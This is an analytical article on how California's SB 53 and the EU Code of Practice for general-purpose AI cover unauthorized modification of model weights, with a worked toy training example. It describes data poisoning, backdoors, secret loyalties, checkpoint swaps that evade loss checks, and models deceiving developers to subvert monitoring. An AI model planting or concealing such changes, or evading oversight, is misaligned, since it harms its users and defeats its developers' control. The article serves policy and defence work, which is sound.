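# Unauthorized modification of model weights in California's SB 53 and the EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI

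## What it means to change a model's weights without permission

Model weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how an artificial intelligence (AI) model turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. An unauthorized modification is a change to the weights made without permission from someone entitled to give it. It can alter every answer the model gives or only a few. In 2025 California enacted a statute known as SB 53, and the European Union published a voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Both set out how developers of the most capable models should protect weights that they have not released.

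### Weights, training and checkpoints

The model behind a chatbot is a neural network, which is a very long calculation made up of layers of multiplication and addition. Some of the numbers in the calculation come from the user's text. The rest are the weights, which the EU Code calls "parameters". A frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, has hundreds of billions or even trillions of them. Programmers don't pick their values. According to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an unofficial copy of the act, SB 53 defines a model weight as "a numerical parameter in a frontier model that is adjusted through training" and that helps turn inputs into outputs.

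Training consists of small corrections, repeated a very large number of times. The training program runs the model on an example and compares the output with the one that the example calls for. It expresses the gap between them as a single number, the loss. For each weight it then computes the gradient, which tells it how the loss would change if that weight went up a little. Then it moves the weight a short way in the direction that lowers the loss:

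new weight = old weight − (step size × gradient)

A toy model with a single weight illustrates how training changes weights. Its output is the weight times the input, and its loss is the square of the error. The weight starts at 2, the input is 2 and the right answer is 6. The model outputs 4, so the loss is (4 − 6)² = 4. The gradient is 2 × (4 − 6) × 2 = −8, and with a step size of 0.05 the new weight is 2 − 0.05 × (−8) = 2.4. On the same input the model now outputs 4.8, and the loss falls to 1.44. Real training updates all the weights at once, over batches of examples.

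The training program saves the current weights to disk at intervals. A copy saved during or after training is called a checkpoint. Developers keep checkpoints so that they can resume a run after a machine fails and test the model at different stages. The model that eventually goes into service is also a checkpoint, chosen by the developer.

A model's weights are numbers in files, so a developer can keep them in one place and guard it. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organization RAND, contrasts them in this respect with the know-how behind a model, which is scattered across code, documents, conversations and people's heads. The contrast applies less neatly to the training pipeline, but securing the data, code, reward signals, machines and staff decisions that produce the weights is still a much bigger job than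 securing the weight files.

### Copying weights and altering them

Security specialists distinguish confidentiality, which means protecting information from being read or copied, from integrity, which means protecting it from being altered. Someone who steals a copy of a model's weights breaches confidentiality but leaves the original unchanged, so the harm comes from what the thief does with the copy. Changing the weights without permission breaches integrity, even if nothing is stolen, and the harm comes from the developer's own model, which its customers go on using.

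Some defences work against both theft and tampering. Giving fewer staff access to the weights reduces the number who could copy or edit them. Other defences work against only one. A cap on how much data can leave the network seriously hinders a thief, who has to move a very large file, but doesn't stop an employee from changing some training examples inside the network.

Most of the early work on securing model weights was about theft. The best-known study is RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights: Preventing Theft and Misuse of Frontier Models* (2024). In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) object that nobody has written an equivalent for tampering that maps the threats and defines levels of security. They are making the case for their own subject, but their account is useful because it is broad. They define the integrity of an AI system to cover its weights, its training data, and the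 hardware and software used to train and run it. They divide attacks into sabotage, which makes a model perform worse, and subversion, which makes it serve the attacker.

General definitions of integrity are less clear on whether the word covers how something was created. The *integrity* entry in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) collects some two dozen definitions, two of which differ in how they apply to model weights. Under one, data have integrity if nobody has altered them without authority "since it was created, transmitted, or stored". This definition fits a finished checkpoint better than weights in the middle of training, which the training program rewrites at every step, and it leaves out anything that went wrong before the data existed. Under the other, data have integrity if they have been "modified only in a specified and authorized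 manner". A weight could change a million times and still meet that test if each change followed the developer's specification, but it arguably would fail if it changed because someone had planted a false training example. Neither definition mentions machine learning, but together they support both a narrow and a wide reading of "unauthorized modification" in its ordinary security sense.

### Where a change can enter

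*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) divides system development into sourcing data, pretraining, post-training and integrating the model into a product. These steps often overlap in practice, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), but the order is good enough for following one model from start to finish.

**Training data.** The developer first collects an immense number of examples from across the internet, and its staff filter out duplicates and harmful material. What is left is used for pretraining, the first and usually the longest stage of training. Anyone who can publish a web page or a code repository has some chance of getting material into that collection. Data poisoning means planting material there so that the model learns behaviour its developer did not intend, such as a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears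 only when a particular trigger is present. A small number of documents may be enough. Banerjee and Aarne cite an experiment in which 250 sufficed for models of up to 13 billion parameters. An outsider, though, cannot tell whether the planted text will survive the filters or have the intended effect. A person who replaces a good filter with a poor one can also let poisoned material through without touching the data.

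In post-training, which comes next, the developer trains the model on a smaller and more selective set of examples to make it follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests. Most of this data is private, so poisoning it usually requires inside access. But where a company trains on its users' ratings, a group of users could gradually change the model by giving bad answers a thumbs-up. Banerjee and Aarne think companies probably vet post-training data less strictly than web data, because companies expect attacks from the internet more than from their own staff. They cite no figures for this, and it would be hard to check from outside.

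**Training code and reward signal.** Post-training usually includes reinforcement learning, in which the model produces an answer, a program or a person scores it, and the training program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The score is the reward signal. Someone who alters the scoring rule can change what the model learns without changing any document in the training set. Someone who alters the training code can do the same, or can just make the run slow and wasteful. Banerjee and Aarne consider it quite plausible that attackers would use bugs in the training infrastructure to waste training runs, but they leave such attacks outside the scope of their study.

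Someone tampering with a saved checkpoint can edit the weights directly, without any training. Banerjee and Aarne are not very worried about crude edits, because zeroed weights are visible and random noise raises the loss, which developers record at each checkpoint. But a careful edit that preserves ordinary performance may not change the loss. Banerjee and Aarne worry more about a model swap, in which an attacker trains a poisoned version elsewhere and replaces the real file with it. If the swap happens partway through training, the rest of the run builds on the poisoned version.

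To serve customers, the developer loads copies of the chosen checkpoint onto many machines. An attacker who reaches those machines can replace the copies there while the original in storage stays intact. Tampering is easiest to check for at this stage, because the developer can compute a hash, a short fingerprint of the file, and compare it with that of the approved version. During training there is no approved version to compare with, because the correct weights change at every step. An attacker who reaches the machines can also change the standing instructions that accompany each request to the model. This changes the model's behaviour but none of its weights, so it is not a modification of weights on any reading.

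| Point of entry | What the tamperer changes | How the weights change |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Documents, examples or ratings, or the filters that select them | Through training |
| Training code or reward signal | The program that computes the updates, or the scores that steer them | Through training |
| Saved checkpoint | The stored numbers, or the whole file | Directly; any later training builds on the altered copy |
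| Weights loaded for use | The copy on the machines that serve customers | Directly |

The distinction in the last column is real, but it can't be detected from the weights. Suppose someone wants the toy model's weight to be 3.2 after its first step, where honest training would give 2.4. One way is to open the checkpoint and type in 3.2. Another is to change the recorded answer in the training data from 6 to 10, so that the developer's own program computes a gradient of −24 and writes 3.2. A third is to change the step size in the code from 0.05 to 0.15. All three produce identical files, so telling them apart requires a record of what happened to the data, the code and the file.

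An insider is a person or AI system with legitimate access to the developer's sensitive resources. If an insider secretly changes a model, everyone who later relies on the model inherits the change without knowing. The most worrying such change is a secret loyalty, which *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* defines as a model advancing the interests of a specific actor, such as a hostile state or an executive at an AI company, without the knowledge of operators, auditors and users. Banerjee and Aarne consider executives especially difficult to guard against because they can often override the security controls that would stop anyone else.

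### A statute and a voluntary code

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is a California statute that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025 and that took effect on 1 January 2026. The state's Attorney General can bring civil actions under it, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* explains. The Code of Practice is voluntary, but companies that sign and follow it can use it to demonstrate compliance with the EU AI Act, according to the European Commission's press release of 10 July 2025, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*. The AI Act itself is binding, as Georgetown University's CSET (2025) stresses, and it obliges providers of the most advanced models to secure them whether or not they sign the Code.

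SB 53 lists unauthorized modification of unreleased weights alongside their transfer. The Code's main security commitment covers release, access and theft, and mentions sabotage of training only in an appendix. Neither wording settles how to treat the toy model. A tamperer who edits the checkpoint writes the weight without permission, but if the tamperer edits the data or code instead, an authorized program writes the weight from corrupted inputs. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* urges developers to treat the integrity of the whole training pipeline as a security problem. It is much less clear that either text requires this, since the duties may cover only how weights are stored and not how they are made.

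## California's SB 53: the clause on unreleased weights

SB 53 addresses the protection of model weights in only one of the ten topics that a developer's framework must cover. Section 22757.12(a) of California's Business and Professions Code requires some developers to publish this framework, which describes how they manage severe risks. The seventh topic, in the official text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), is the developer's "cybersecurity practices" for protecting unreleased model weights against "unauthorized modification or transfer" by "internal or external parties". The act defines "model weight" but no other term in this clause, so whether the clause covers tampering during training depends on how one reads the undefined terms.

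### Who is bound, and to what

The act defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a frontier model, which is a model whose training uses more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original run. Only large frontier developers must publish a framework. These are companies whose gross revenues, together with those of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. A start-up above the computing threshold but below the revenue one must report certain incidents and publish a short report on each model it deploys, though it doesn't have to tell anyone how it guards its weights.

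Business groups objected to this line between large and small companies while the bill was pending. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 11 September, reproduces a joint letter from the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations. They argued that small companies can build models as risky as those of large ones, and gave the Chinese company DeepSeek as their example. The argument is fairly strong for weight security, which is expensive.

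A large developer must publish a framework on its website describing how it "approaches" each of the ten topics. It must comply with the framework, review it at least once a year, and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. The Attorney General can seek a penalty if a large developer fails to publish a compliant document, breaks its own framework, fails to report an incident, or makes a materially false or misleading statement about its compliance. A statement made in good faith is exempt if it was reasonable under the circumstances.

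The duty to comply makes a developer's promises enforceable, but the developer decides what to promise. Suppose a company's framework says that two people must approve every change to a training run. The company violates the framework if it lets one engineer make a change alone. If the framework instead promised only "appropriate access controls", the company could probably let engineers make such changes alone every day without violating it. Precise commitments therefore expose a developer to a greater risk of penalties, which gives its lawyers a good reason to prefer vague wording.

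The Legislature chose this design knowingly. According to the September committee analysis, the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for the disclosures. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025) explains that the bill requires publication "rather than dictating safety standards", and quotes the bill's sponsors making the same point about technical standards. Anthropic, which supported the bill, praised it for using "disclosure requirements rather than the prescriptive technical mandates" of the previous year's attempt.

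The act may still set a very low minimum requirement. It defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", and a statement that the company does nothing to protect its weights would probably not qualify. However, the committee wrote that developers must explain "whether and how" they manage such risks, which would allow a developer to say that it does not. One of the act's findings says that safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care", but a finding imposes no duty. At most, the clause seems to require that a developer have some practice for protecting weights and describe it. The act does not stop the developer from weakening that practice later, provided it publishes the change and its reasons in time.

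Readers of a framework may not see the whole description either. A developer may redact whatever it must to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It has to describe the character of each redaction and justify it, as far as the same concerns allow, and keep the unredacted information for five years. Of the ten topics, the one on weights is the most natural to redact, since a detailed account of defences would help an attacker. The duty to comply arguably extends to the redacted passages, because they are part of the developer's framework, but outsiders would have no way of checking compliance with them.

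### "Unreleased"

"Unreleased" could mean that the developer has not published the weights for download, or that it has not yet deployed the model. The difference matters for many commercial models, because companies offer them through a website or a paid interface but keep the weights private. The clause would cover those weights for as long as they stay private under the first reading, but only until the model is deployed under the second.

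The argument for reading "unreleased" as "undeployed" relies on another part of the act. The act defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software, but it doesn't define "release". When a developer deploys a model, it must publish a transparency report that includes "the release date of the frontier model". Many models' weights never become public, so "release" must mean deployment there. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection used the words in the same way. It wrote in one sentence that transparency reports deal with "deployed models" and only cover "models that have been released". Elsewhere it described developers releasing tools in "open-source or closed-source formats".

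On the other side, the Legislature had a defined term available and didn't write "undeployed". The release date is also that of a model, while the clause concerns weights, and a company can release a model without releasing its weights. Reading "unreleased" as "unpublished" would exempt developers that have put their weights on the internet, which makes sense because they can't stop strangers from altering their own copies. Reading it as "undeployed" would remove the protection once the model acquires customers, when tampering can hurt the most people. "Unpublished" therefore looks like the better reading, although the release date is a real difficulty for it.

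The dispute matters mainly for the copies of the weights that a developer uses to serve customers. Weights still in training are unpublished and undeployed, as are the weights of a model that only the developer's own staff use. A model given to outside testers is also undeployed, because the definition of "deploy" excludes access given mainly for developing or evaluating the model.

### When a model becomes a "frontier model"

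The definition of a model weight causes more trouble for training because, read literally, it leaves out the early part of a run. A model weight is a parameter "in a frontier model", and a frontier model is one that "was trained" using more than 10^26 operations. Suppose a developer plans a run of 4 × 10^26 operations. A checkpoint saved during the first quarter of the run wouldn't belong to a frontier model, so the numbers in it wouldn't be model weights and the clause wouldn't cover them. If someone planted a backdoor during that quarter, the clause wouldn't apply until the weights already carried it.

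The definition of a frontier developer suggests that a model can be a frontier model before its training crosses the computing threshold. It includes a person who has "initiated the training of" a frontier model and who "intends to use" enough computing power. Nobody could start training a frontier model if a model became one only after crossing the threshold. The definition of catastrophic risk also lists a developer's "development" of a frontier model separately from its storage, use and deployment, and development includes the period before the model is finished.

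A lawyer for the developer could reply that the drafters wrote about developers in forward-looking terms and about models in the past tense, and that a court should respect the difference. The forward-looking terms serve their own purpose, which is to bind a company that is in the middle of its first big run and has no finished frontier model yet. This argument is respectable, but it has the strange result that the same files on the same servers become protected partway through a run. It is also hard to imagine a developer relying on it to run weaker security for the first few weeks of training. The literal reading would matter most if the Attorney General later alleged that a developer had broken its framework early in a run.

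This problem mostly doesn't arise in post-training. The computing power used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning is added to that of the original run, so a model that passed 10^26 operations in pretraining is already over the threshold.

### "Unauthorized modification"

Directly editing the weights in a checkpoint without permission is an unauthorized modification on any reading. An unapproved fine-tuning job should count too, because the act treats training as a way of modifying a model when it refers to "fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications".

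It is harder to say whether anyone modified a weight without authorization when an approved run uses tampered data. In the toy model, someone changed the recorded answer in the training data, so the developer's own program set the weight to 3.2 instead of 2.4.

The argument that nobody modified the weights without authorization relies on the definition of a model weight as a number that is "adjusted through training". A training run is meant to change weights. If the developer approved the run, it authorized the program to write whatever numbers it computed, and the program did so. The tamperer altered a data file without permission, but the clause protects weights and doesn't mention data, training code or reward signals, which the Legislature could have listed if it wanted to protect them.

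The opposing argument is that permission to train on one dataset doesn't cover training on another. If an insider swaps the data after the developer approves a run, nobody with authority has agreed to the run that takes place or to the weights it produces. This reading fits the definition of integrity in NIST's glossary that requires changes to happen in a specified and authorized manner. It also treats two ways of producing an identical file alike, which matters because someone who wants that file may use whichever way is less well guarded.

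It is somewhat easier to argue that corrupting post-training modifies a model's weights than that corrupting pretraining does, because the act distinguishes the "original training run" from the modifications that a developer applies to "a preceding foundation model". The weights exist from the first step of pretraining and change at every step after it, so corrupting pretraining modifies them too. But a judge unfamiliar with checkpoints might be drawn to the view that pretraining creates the weights, and that a person who corrupts it has therefore modified nothing.

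The case for coverage is weakest when an outsider plants text on a public web page and the developer's own software collects it. The developer chose to gather web pages, the page passed its filters, and its staff approved the training run. The outsider did cause a change the developer never wanted. But calling this a modification of the weights "by external parties" reads the phrase very broadly, and would make every attempt to influence what models learn from the web an attack on the weights.

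### "Cybersecurity practices" and the instruction to read the act liberally

Even when tampering counts as an unauthorized modification, the developer only has to describe its cybersecurity practices against it. Access controls, encryption and logs of who changed which file are clearly cybersecurity practices. Searching a dataset for planted examples is less obviously one, and testing a finished model for backdoors looks more like safety research. A developer could do both without describing them in this part of its framework.

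The text gives some support to a broader reading. The clause covers internal parties, and ordinary defences against intruders do little to stop people who already have access. Measures that work against insiders, such as requiring a second person to approve changes, are largely organizational, and the definition of a framework includes organizational protocols. It would be odd for a developer to describe how it controls its staff's changes to the checkpoint files but not to the code that writes them.

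Under section 5(b), the act "shall be liberally construed to effectuate its purposes". The findings at the start of the act are mostly about transparency, and the Legislature declares its intent "to create more transparency". A liberal reading therefore supports asking developers to describe more of what they do, including how they protect the training pipeline. It gives much less support to a claim that a developer should have had a defence it never promised.

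A liberal reading cannot easily supply things that the drafters left out. It is most useful where the act's own words are ambiguous, as "unreleased", "frontier model" and "modification" are, and it favours the wider meaning of each. It is less useful for extending a clause about weights to training data. The clause probably covers weights throughout training, and covers insiders who alter them by direct edits or unapproved training jobs. Extending it to secret changes in the data or code of an approved run is reasonable but contestable. A developer whose framework dealt only with access to the weight files would have a decent defence.

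### When tampering becomes a reportable incident

Separately from the framework, SB 53 requires every frontier developer to report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. The penalties section applies only to large frontier developers, so a smaller developer that fails to report an incident faces no fine under it.

One of the four parts of the definition of a critical safety incident covers unauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration of a frontier model's weights. This part doesn't contain the word "unreleased", so it applies to deployed models too. But an event counts only if it "results in death or bodily injury". A strained reading would limit that condition to exfiltration, but it probably applies to all three acts, because the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists among the recent amendments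 a narrowing of some incident categories to those that "actually result in harm".

A developer might be a month away from deploying a coding model when an engineer discovers that someone has altered the post-training examples, so that the model writes code with a hidden security hole whenever a request contains a certain phrase. The developer destroys the checkpoint, retrains from an earlier one and tells nobody. The clause on weights doesn't require a report because no one has been hurt, even if everyone agrees that this was an unauthorized modification.

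The other three clauses don't obviously help. One covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized, meaning that a frontier model contributed to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of a kind the act specifies. Another covers loss of control that causes death or bodily injury. Neither applies to a model that has harmed no one.

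The last kind of reportable incident requires no injury. It occurs when a frontier model uses "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. The backdoor in the coding model doesn't fit well because it is aimed at customers. A backdoor that made a model switch off the developer's monitoring during ordinary internal work might fit. But the definition excludes behaviour that appears in an evaluation designed to elicit it, so the developer would again have nothing to report if its testers found the backdoor by looking for this behaviour.

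A shorter deadline applies if a "critical safety incident" poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, and the developer must then tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Under the first limb of the definition, tampering with weights isn't a critical safety incident until someone has been injured, so that limb doesn't cover a dangerous backdoor that nobody has triggered yet.

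The definition looks even stranger when the harm is to property. Suppose the coding model goes into service and criminals use its security holes to steal $200 million from customers. The developer still has nothing to report under either limb, because the theft injures nobody and is too small to count as catastrophic.

SB 53's whistleblower chapter, which is part of the Labor Code, has its own definition of a critical safety incident. Its clause on weights includes "damage to, or loss of, property", and it applies to foundation models generally, with no computing threshold. The $200 million theft qualifies under this definition, assuming that the altered examples count as a modification of the weights. However, the definition only determines which employees the chapter protects, namely those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of such incidents. It doesn't expand what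 the company has to report.

The state could still learn of the backdoor from an engineer in that position. The chapter protects covered employees who tell the Attorney General that their employer has violated the act, if they have reasonable cause to believe it. If the framework promised controls over training data and the company never used them, the engineer could report that violation and describe the backdoor, even if it had caused no injury. The company might also have to disclose the backdoor. Large developers send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. The summary should include the backdoor if the developer had assessed it as such a risk, but a developer that had treated it as an ordinary bug would have no assessment to summarize.

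### How the clause changed during 2025

AGORA dates the bill's introduction to 7 January 2025. In June, an expert group convened by the Governor issued its final report on frontier AI. The bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, added the requirement to publish safety documents the following month, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. In a letter quoted by the Office of Senate Floor Analyses, the bill's sponsors traced the cybersecurity requirement to the expert group's recommendations.

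The July version of the bill already contained the phrase "unauthorized modification". The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysed that version in an earlier document, *SB 53* (2025), for a hearing on 16 July. The phrase remained in the final version, but almost all the text around it changed.

| | Bill as amended on 8 July 2025 | Enacted text |
|---|---|---|
| What the developer describes | Its cybersecurity practices, and how it secures unreleased weights | Its cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased weights |
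| How fully | "In specific detail" | How it "approaches" the topic |
| Models in question | Foundation models of a large developer | Frontier models, above 10^26 operations |
| When unauthorized modification is an incident | Always | Only if it results in death or bodily injury |
| Who receives incident reports | Attorney General | Office of Emergency Services |
| Maximum penalty | Left blank | $1 million per violation |

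The change in the first row matters for tampering during training. The July text required developers to describe their cybersecurity practices and, separately, how they secured unreleased weights. Protection of training code and data would have fallen under the first part, with no need to settle what counts as a modification. The enacted text joins the two parts with "to", so it covers only practices aimed at securing those weights. None of the legislative analyses explains the change, which may have been an attempt to shorten the sentence.

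The early-checkpoint problem also arose after July. Amendments the committee proposed that month defined a model weight as a parameter "in a foundation model", with no computing threshold, so a checkpoint from the first week of a training run would have qualified if it met the general description of a foundation model. Later amendments replaced "foundation" with "frontier". The September analysis lists the exclusion of models below the threshold among changes made to address opposition concerns. The change was evidently meant to exclude small models, and nothing suggests that anyone meant to exclude the early stages of large ones. This is another reason not to read "was trained" too literally.

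The July version of SB 53 required developers to report any unauthorized modification of a foundation model's weights within 15 days, whether or not it did harm. The developer with the backdoored coding model would have had to tell the Attorney General, unless it could show that corrupting the data wasn't a modification. The Legislature clearly meant to remove this incident-reporting duty when it amended the bill in September.

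By September, amendments had also removed the annual independent audits that the July committee version would have required from 2030. Auditors would have recorded cases where a developer's protocol "has not been stated clearly enough" to judge compliance. The July version would also have allowed penalties of up to $10 million for repeated knowing violations that created a material risk of death, serious injury or catastrophe. By September the maximum was $1 million. The business groups that still wanted changes wrote that they appreciated that frameworks no longer had to be as detailed. The Assembly passed the bill on 12 September by 45 votes to 7.

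The committee's analyses are of limited help in interpreting the clause. Those from July and September both describe it as covering safeguards against "unauthorized access or modification", without the word "unreleased", although the clause changed between them. Both also say the bill provides insight into developers' processes from initial training to the period after deployment, which favours reading the act as covering training. But the committee's description of the bill weakened from a "holistic transparency framework" in July to "some insight" in September.

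### Two earlier texts

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), or SB 1047, would have addressed the same risk by requiring developers to secure their models, whereas SB 53 requires developers to describe their security measures and follow them. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the bill would have required developers to put safety protocols in place before training a model, including cybersecurity safeguards and the ability to shut the whole system down. Developers would also have had to hire outside auditors, and the Attorney General could have requested unredacted copies of their records.

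SB 1047 covered a narrower range of tampering than SB 53 in one respect. Its security duty concerned unauthorized access, misuse and unsafe post-training modifications. If "post-training" means after training has finished, the duty leaves out tampering during training. If it means the stage developers call post-training, the duty includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning but still leaves out pretraining. SB 53's clause has no such limit. If someone secretly poisons a developer's pretraining data, the developer can dispute whether anyone modified its weights, but it can argue that the modification came too early for the clause only by relying on the 10^26 threshold.

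Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in 2023 and President Trump revoked in 2025, came closer to identifying the problem. It required companies developing certain powerful models to report to the federal government on how they protected the integrity of the training process against sophisticated threats and, separately, on how they protected model weights. Like SB 53, it required companies to disclose information but set no minimum level of security. However, a company could not have fully complied by describing only how it stored its weights.

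The order offers support to both sides in California. Drafters who wanted to cover the training process could have used its short, well-known wording, and the Legislature didn't. On the other hand, SB 53's clause specifically addresses modification, which the order's question about weights didn't. Weights change mostly through training, so a clause against changing them without permission arguably doesn't need to mention training separately.

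## The EU Code of Practice: theft in the main text, sabotage in an appendix

The EU AI Act's rule on securing the most capable AI models is one short clause. Article 55(1)(d) requires providers, the companies that develop models and put them on the market, to "ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for a model and its physical infrastructure, as reproduced in activeMind.legal's *Article 55*. The clause applies only to "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", which are roughly frontier models that could cause harm on a very large scale. It came into force on 2 August 2025, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*.

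The clause doesn't specify which threats providers must protect against. The Act's recitals, which explain its purpose but create no duties, give more detail. *Recital 114* pairs the cybersecurity duty with risk management over a model's whole lifecycle. *Recital 115* lists the threats that providers should consider: accidental leaks, unauthorized releases, circumvention of safety measures, cyberattacks, unauthorized access and theft. Tampering isn't listed separately, but a break-in that alters the weights is surely a cyberattack. The recital also suggests securing "model weights, algorithms, servers, and data sets". Preventing tampering during training requires guarding the algorithms and data sets as well as the weights.

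### Commitment 6

The Code of Practice sets out the Act's requirements in more detail, and the European Commission and the AI Board have confirmed that it is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance with the Act. The Commission's web page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories; xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

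In Commitment 6 of that chapter, Signatories of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) commit to adequate cybersecurity "along the entire model lifecycle". The purpose is to keep systemic risks acceptable where they could arise from "unauthorised releases, unauthorised access, and/or model theft". That list does not include modification. It also omits cyberattacks and the circumvention of safety measures, both of which appear in recital 115.

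Some tampering falls under the list anyway. An intruder who breaks into the developer's network and edits a checkpoint has gained unauthorized access, and any harm the edited model does arises from that access. The list fits insiders much less well. An engineer whose job requires write access to the checkpoints is authorized to access them, but not to make that particular change, and someone who alters the training data may never access the weights.

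A model is exempt from Commitment 6 if it is less capable than at least one model that anyone can download. The drafters presumably had theft in mind, since a thief gains little by stealing a model when a better one is free. But the exemption makes no sense for tampering, because a backdoor in a mid-range model does just as much harm to a bank that relies on it, whether or not a stronger model is available elsewhere.

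The exemption could also cover models early in a training run. Under the Code's glossary, one model can have many versions, and comparisons between models under Commitment 6 refer to a single version. A checkpoint from the first week of training is much weaker than the best downloadable models. If it counts as a version, it is exempt until further training makes the model more capable than those, a problem similar to the one with SB 53's computing threshold. The better reading is probably that the exemption concerns the model the developer is building. Otherwise the commitment would not cover the start of "the entire model lifecycle", and the Code elsewhere requires Signatories to consider a model's expected capabilities as well as its current ones. A company could still rely on the literal reading.

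The Code is clearer than SB 53 about the meaning of "unreleased", which appears in the appendix on security measures. The glossary doesn't define the word, but the security duty lasts until the developer makes the parameters available for download or securely deletes them, so "unreleased" almost certainly means "unpublished". Weights therefore stay protected while a company uses them to serve customers but keeps them private.

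### The Security Goal and substitute measures

Under Measure 6.1, each Signatory defines a Security Goal, which specifies the attackers its defences should withstand. These must include insiders, "non-state external threats" and any other attackers the Signatory expects. The glossary defines non-state external threats as operations comparable to those of about ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the attack, with major cyberattack infrastructure but no initial access to the target. Insider threats are hostile operations by people or AI systems with access to sensitive resources, as well as accidental leaks. The Measure doesn't name hostile states, but a frontier developer would find it hard to argue that it doesn't expect them.

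A Security Goal identifies attackers but not what they might do. A company could name insiders in its goal and then defend only against insiders who steal. The phrase "hostile operations" covers an insider who sabotages a training run, but Measure 6.1 does not require the company to consider that case separately.

Measure 6.2 requires Signatories to meet the goal with appropriate measures, including those in Appendix 4. The appendix lists at least one measure for each objective. A Signatory may depart from a listed measure, for instance because its computer systems work differently, but must then use an alternative that achieves the same objective.

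Signatories may also phase in their defences as a model becomes more capable. This is reasonable for theft, since a half-trained checkpoint is worth little to a thief, but early tampering can matter as much as late tampering. Pretraining data comes in at the start, when the model can do almost nothing, and a backdoor planted then may survive into the finished product. A company that waits until the model is dangerous to start checking its training data could be too late.

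### What Appendix 4 protects

Appendix 4 has five parts. Appendix 4.1 covers general office security, such as strong passwords and software updates, and 4.5 covers testing the defences and responding to attacks. Parts 4.2 to 4.4 are more specific to AI. The measures they list make it fairly easy to sort their fourteen objectives into confidentiality and integrity, though the European Commission's text doesn't do so.

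| Part | Objective | Listed measure | Mainly protects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.2 | Account for all stored copies | Registry of devices and locations | Confidentiality |
| 4.2 | Prevent copying to unmanaged devices | Access management, with alerts | Confidentiality |
| 4.2 | Prevent access in transit and in storage | Encryption | Confidentiality |
| 4.2 | Prevent access during temporary storage | Decryption only into memory that does not persist | Confidentiality |
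| 4.2 | Prevent access during use | Confidential computing | Both |
| 4.2 | Prevent physical access | Restricted, regularly inspected sites | Both |
| 4.3 | Prevent unnecessary access through software | Explicit authorization of people and programs | Both |
| 4.3 | Reduce exploitable flaws and leaks | Security review of software that reaches the weights | Both |
| 4.3 | Reduce exfiltration | Measures such as limits on output rate | Confidentiality |
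| 4.3 | Reduce insider threats and compromised accounts | Fewer people with direct access | Both |
| 4.4 | Protect against hostile recruits | Background checks | Both |
| 4.4 | Raise awareness of insiders | Staff training | Both |
| 4.4 | Reduce the risk that a model copies itself out | Sandboxes | Confidentiality |
| 4.4 | Reduce sabotage of training and use | Checks on training data | Integrity |

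Several of these entries are debatable. Encryption stops an intruder from reading a file, but someone without the key may still be able to replace it. Some forms of encryption also detect alterations, but the Code specifies only the strength of the encryption and where to keep the keys. Similarly, the registry records where copies are but not what they contain. It would be a good defence against a model swap if it also recorded a hash of each approved copy.

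Confidential computing runs a program in a sealed part of the processor that the rest of the machine can't read or alter. It protects weights in use from someone who has taken over the machine. It doesn't help if the developer loads a training program that an employee has corrupted, because the hardware will run that program as written.

The measures in Appendix 4.3 that limit access to the weights are the most useful against both theft and tampering. A company must explicitly authorize each person and program that needs access, enforce this with multi-factor authentication, and check the authorizations at least every six months. This works well against direct edits to a checkpoint. But the training program itself needs access to the weights, so anyone who can change its code or data can change the weights without being authorized to access them.

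The appendix mentions write access only once, in Appendix 4.4, which requires background checks on employees and contractors who have, or might reasonably obtain, "read or write access" to unreleased parameters or to the systems that control access to them. The drafters evidently noticed that staff can alter weights as well as copy them. However, a background check doesn't examine the changes a person makes to the weights. The requirement also leaves out people who can affect the weights without having access to them, such as a contractor who writes post-training examples.

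The word "integrity" does occur in Appendix 4, in connection with network software and the honesty of staff. It never describes a model.

### The sabotage objective

Only one objective in Appendix 4 is wholly about tampering. Signatories must achieve "reduction of the risk of sabotage to model training and use", and the only measure listed is "checking training data for indications of tampering". In the toy model, such a check might detect that someone had changed the recorded answer from 6 to 10, but it would not detect a changed step size in the training code or a new weight typed into the checkpoint.

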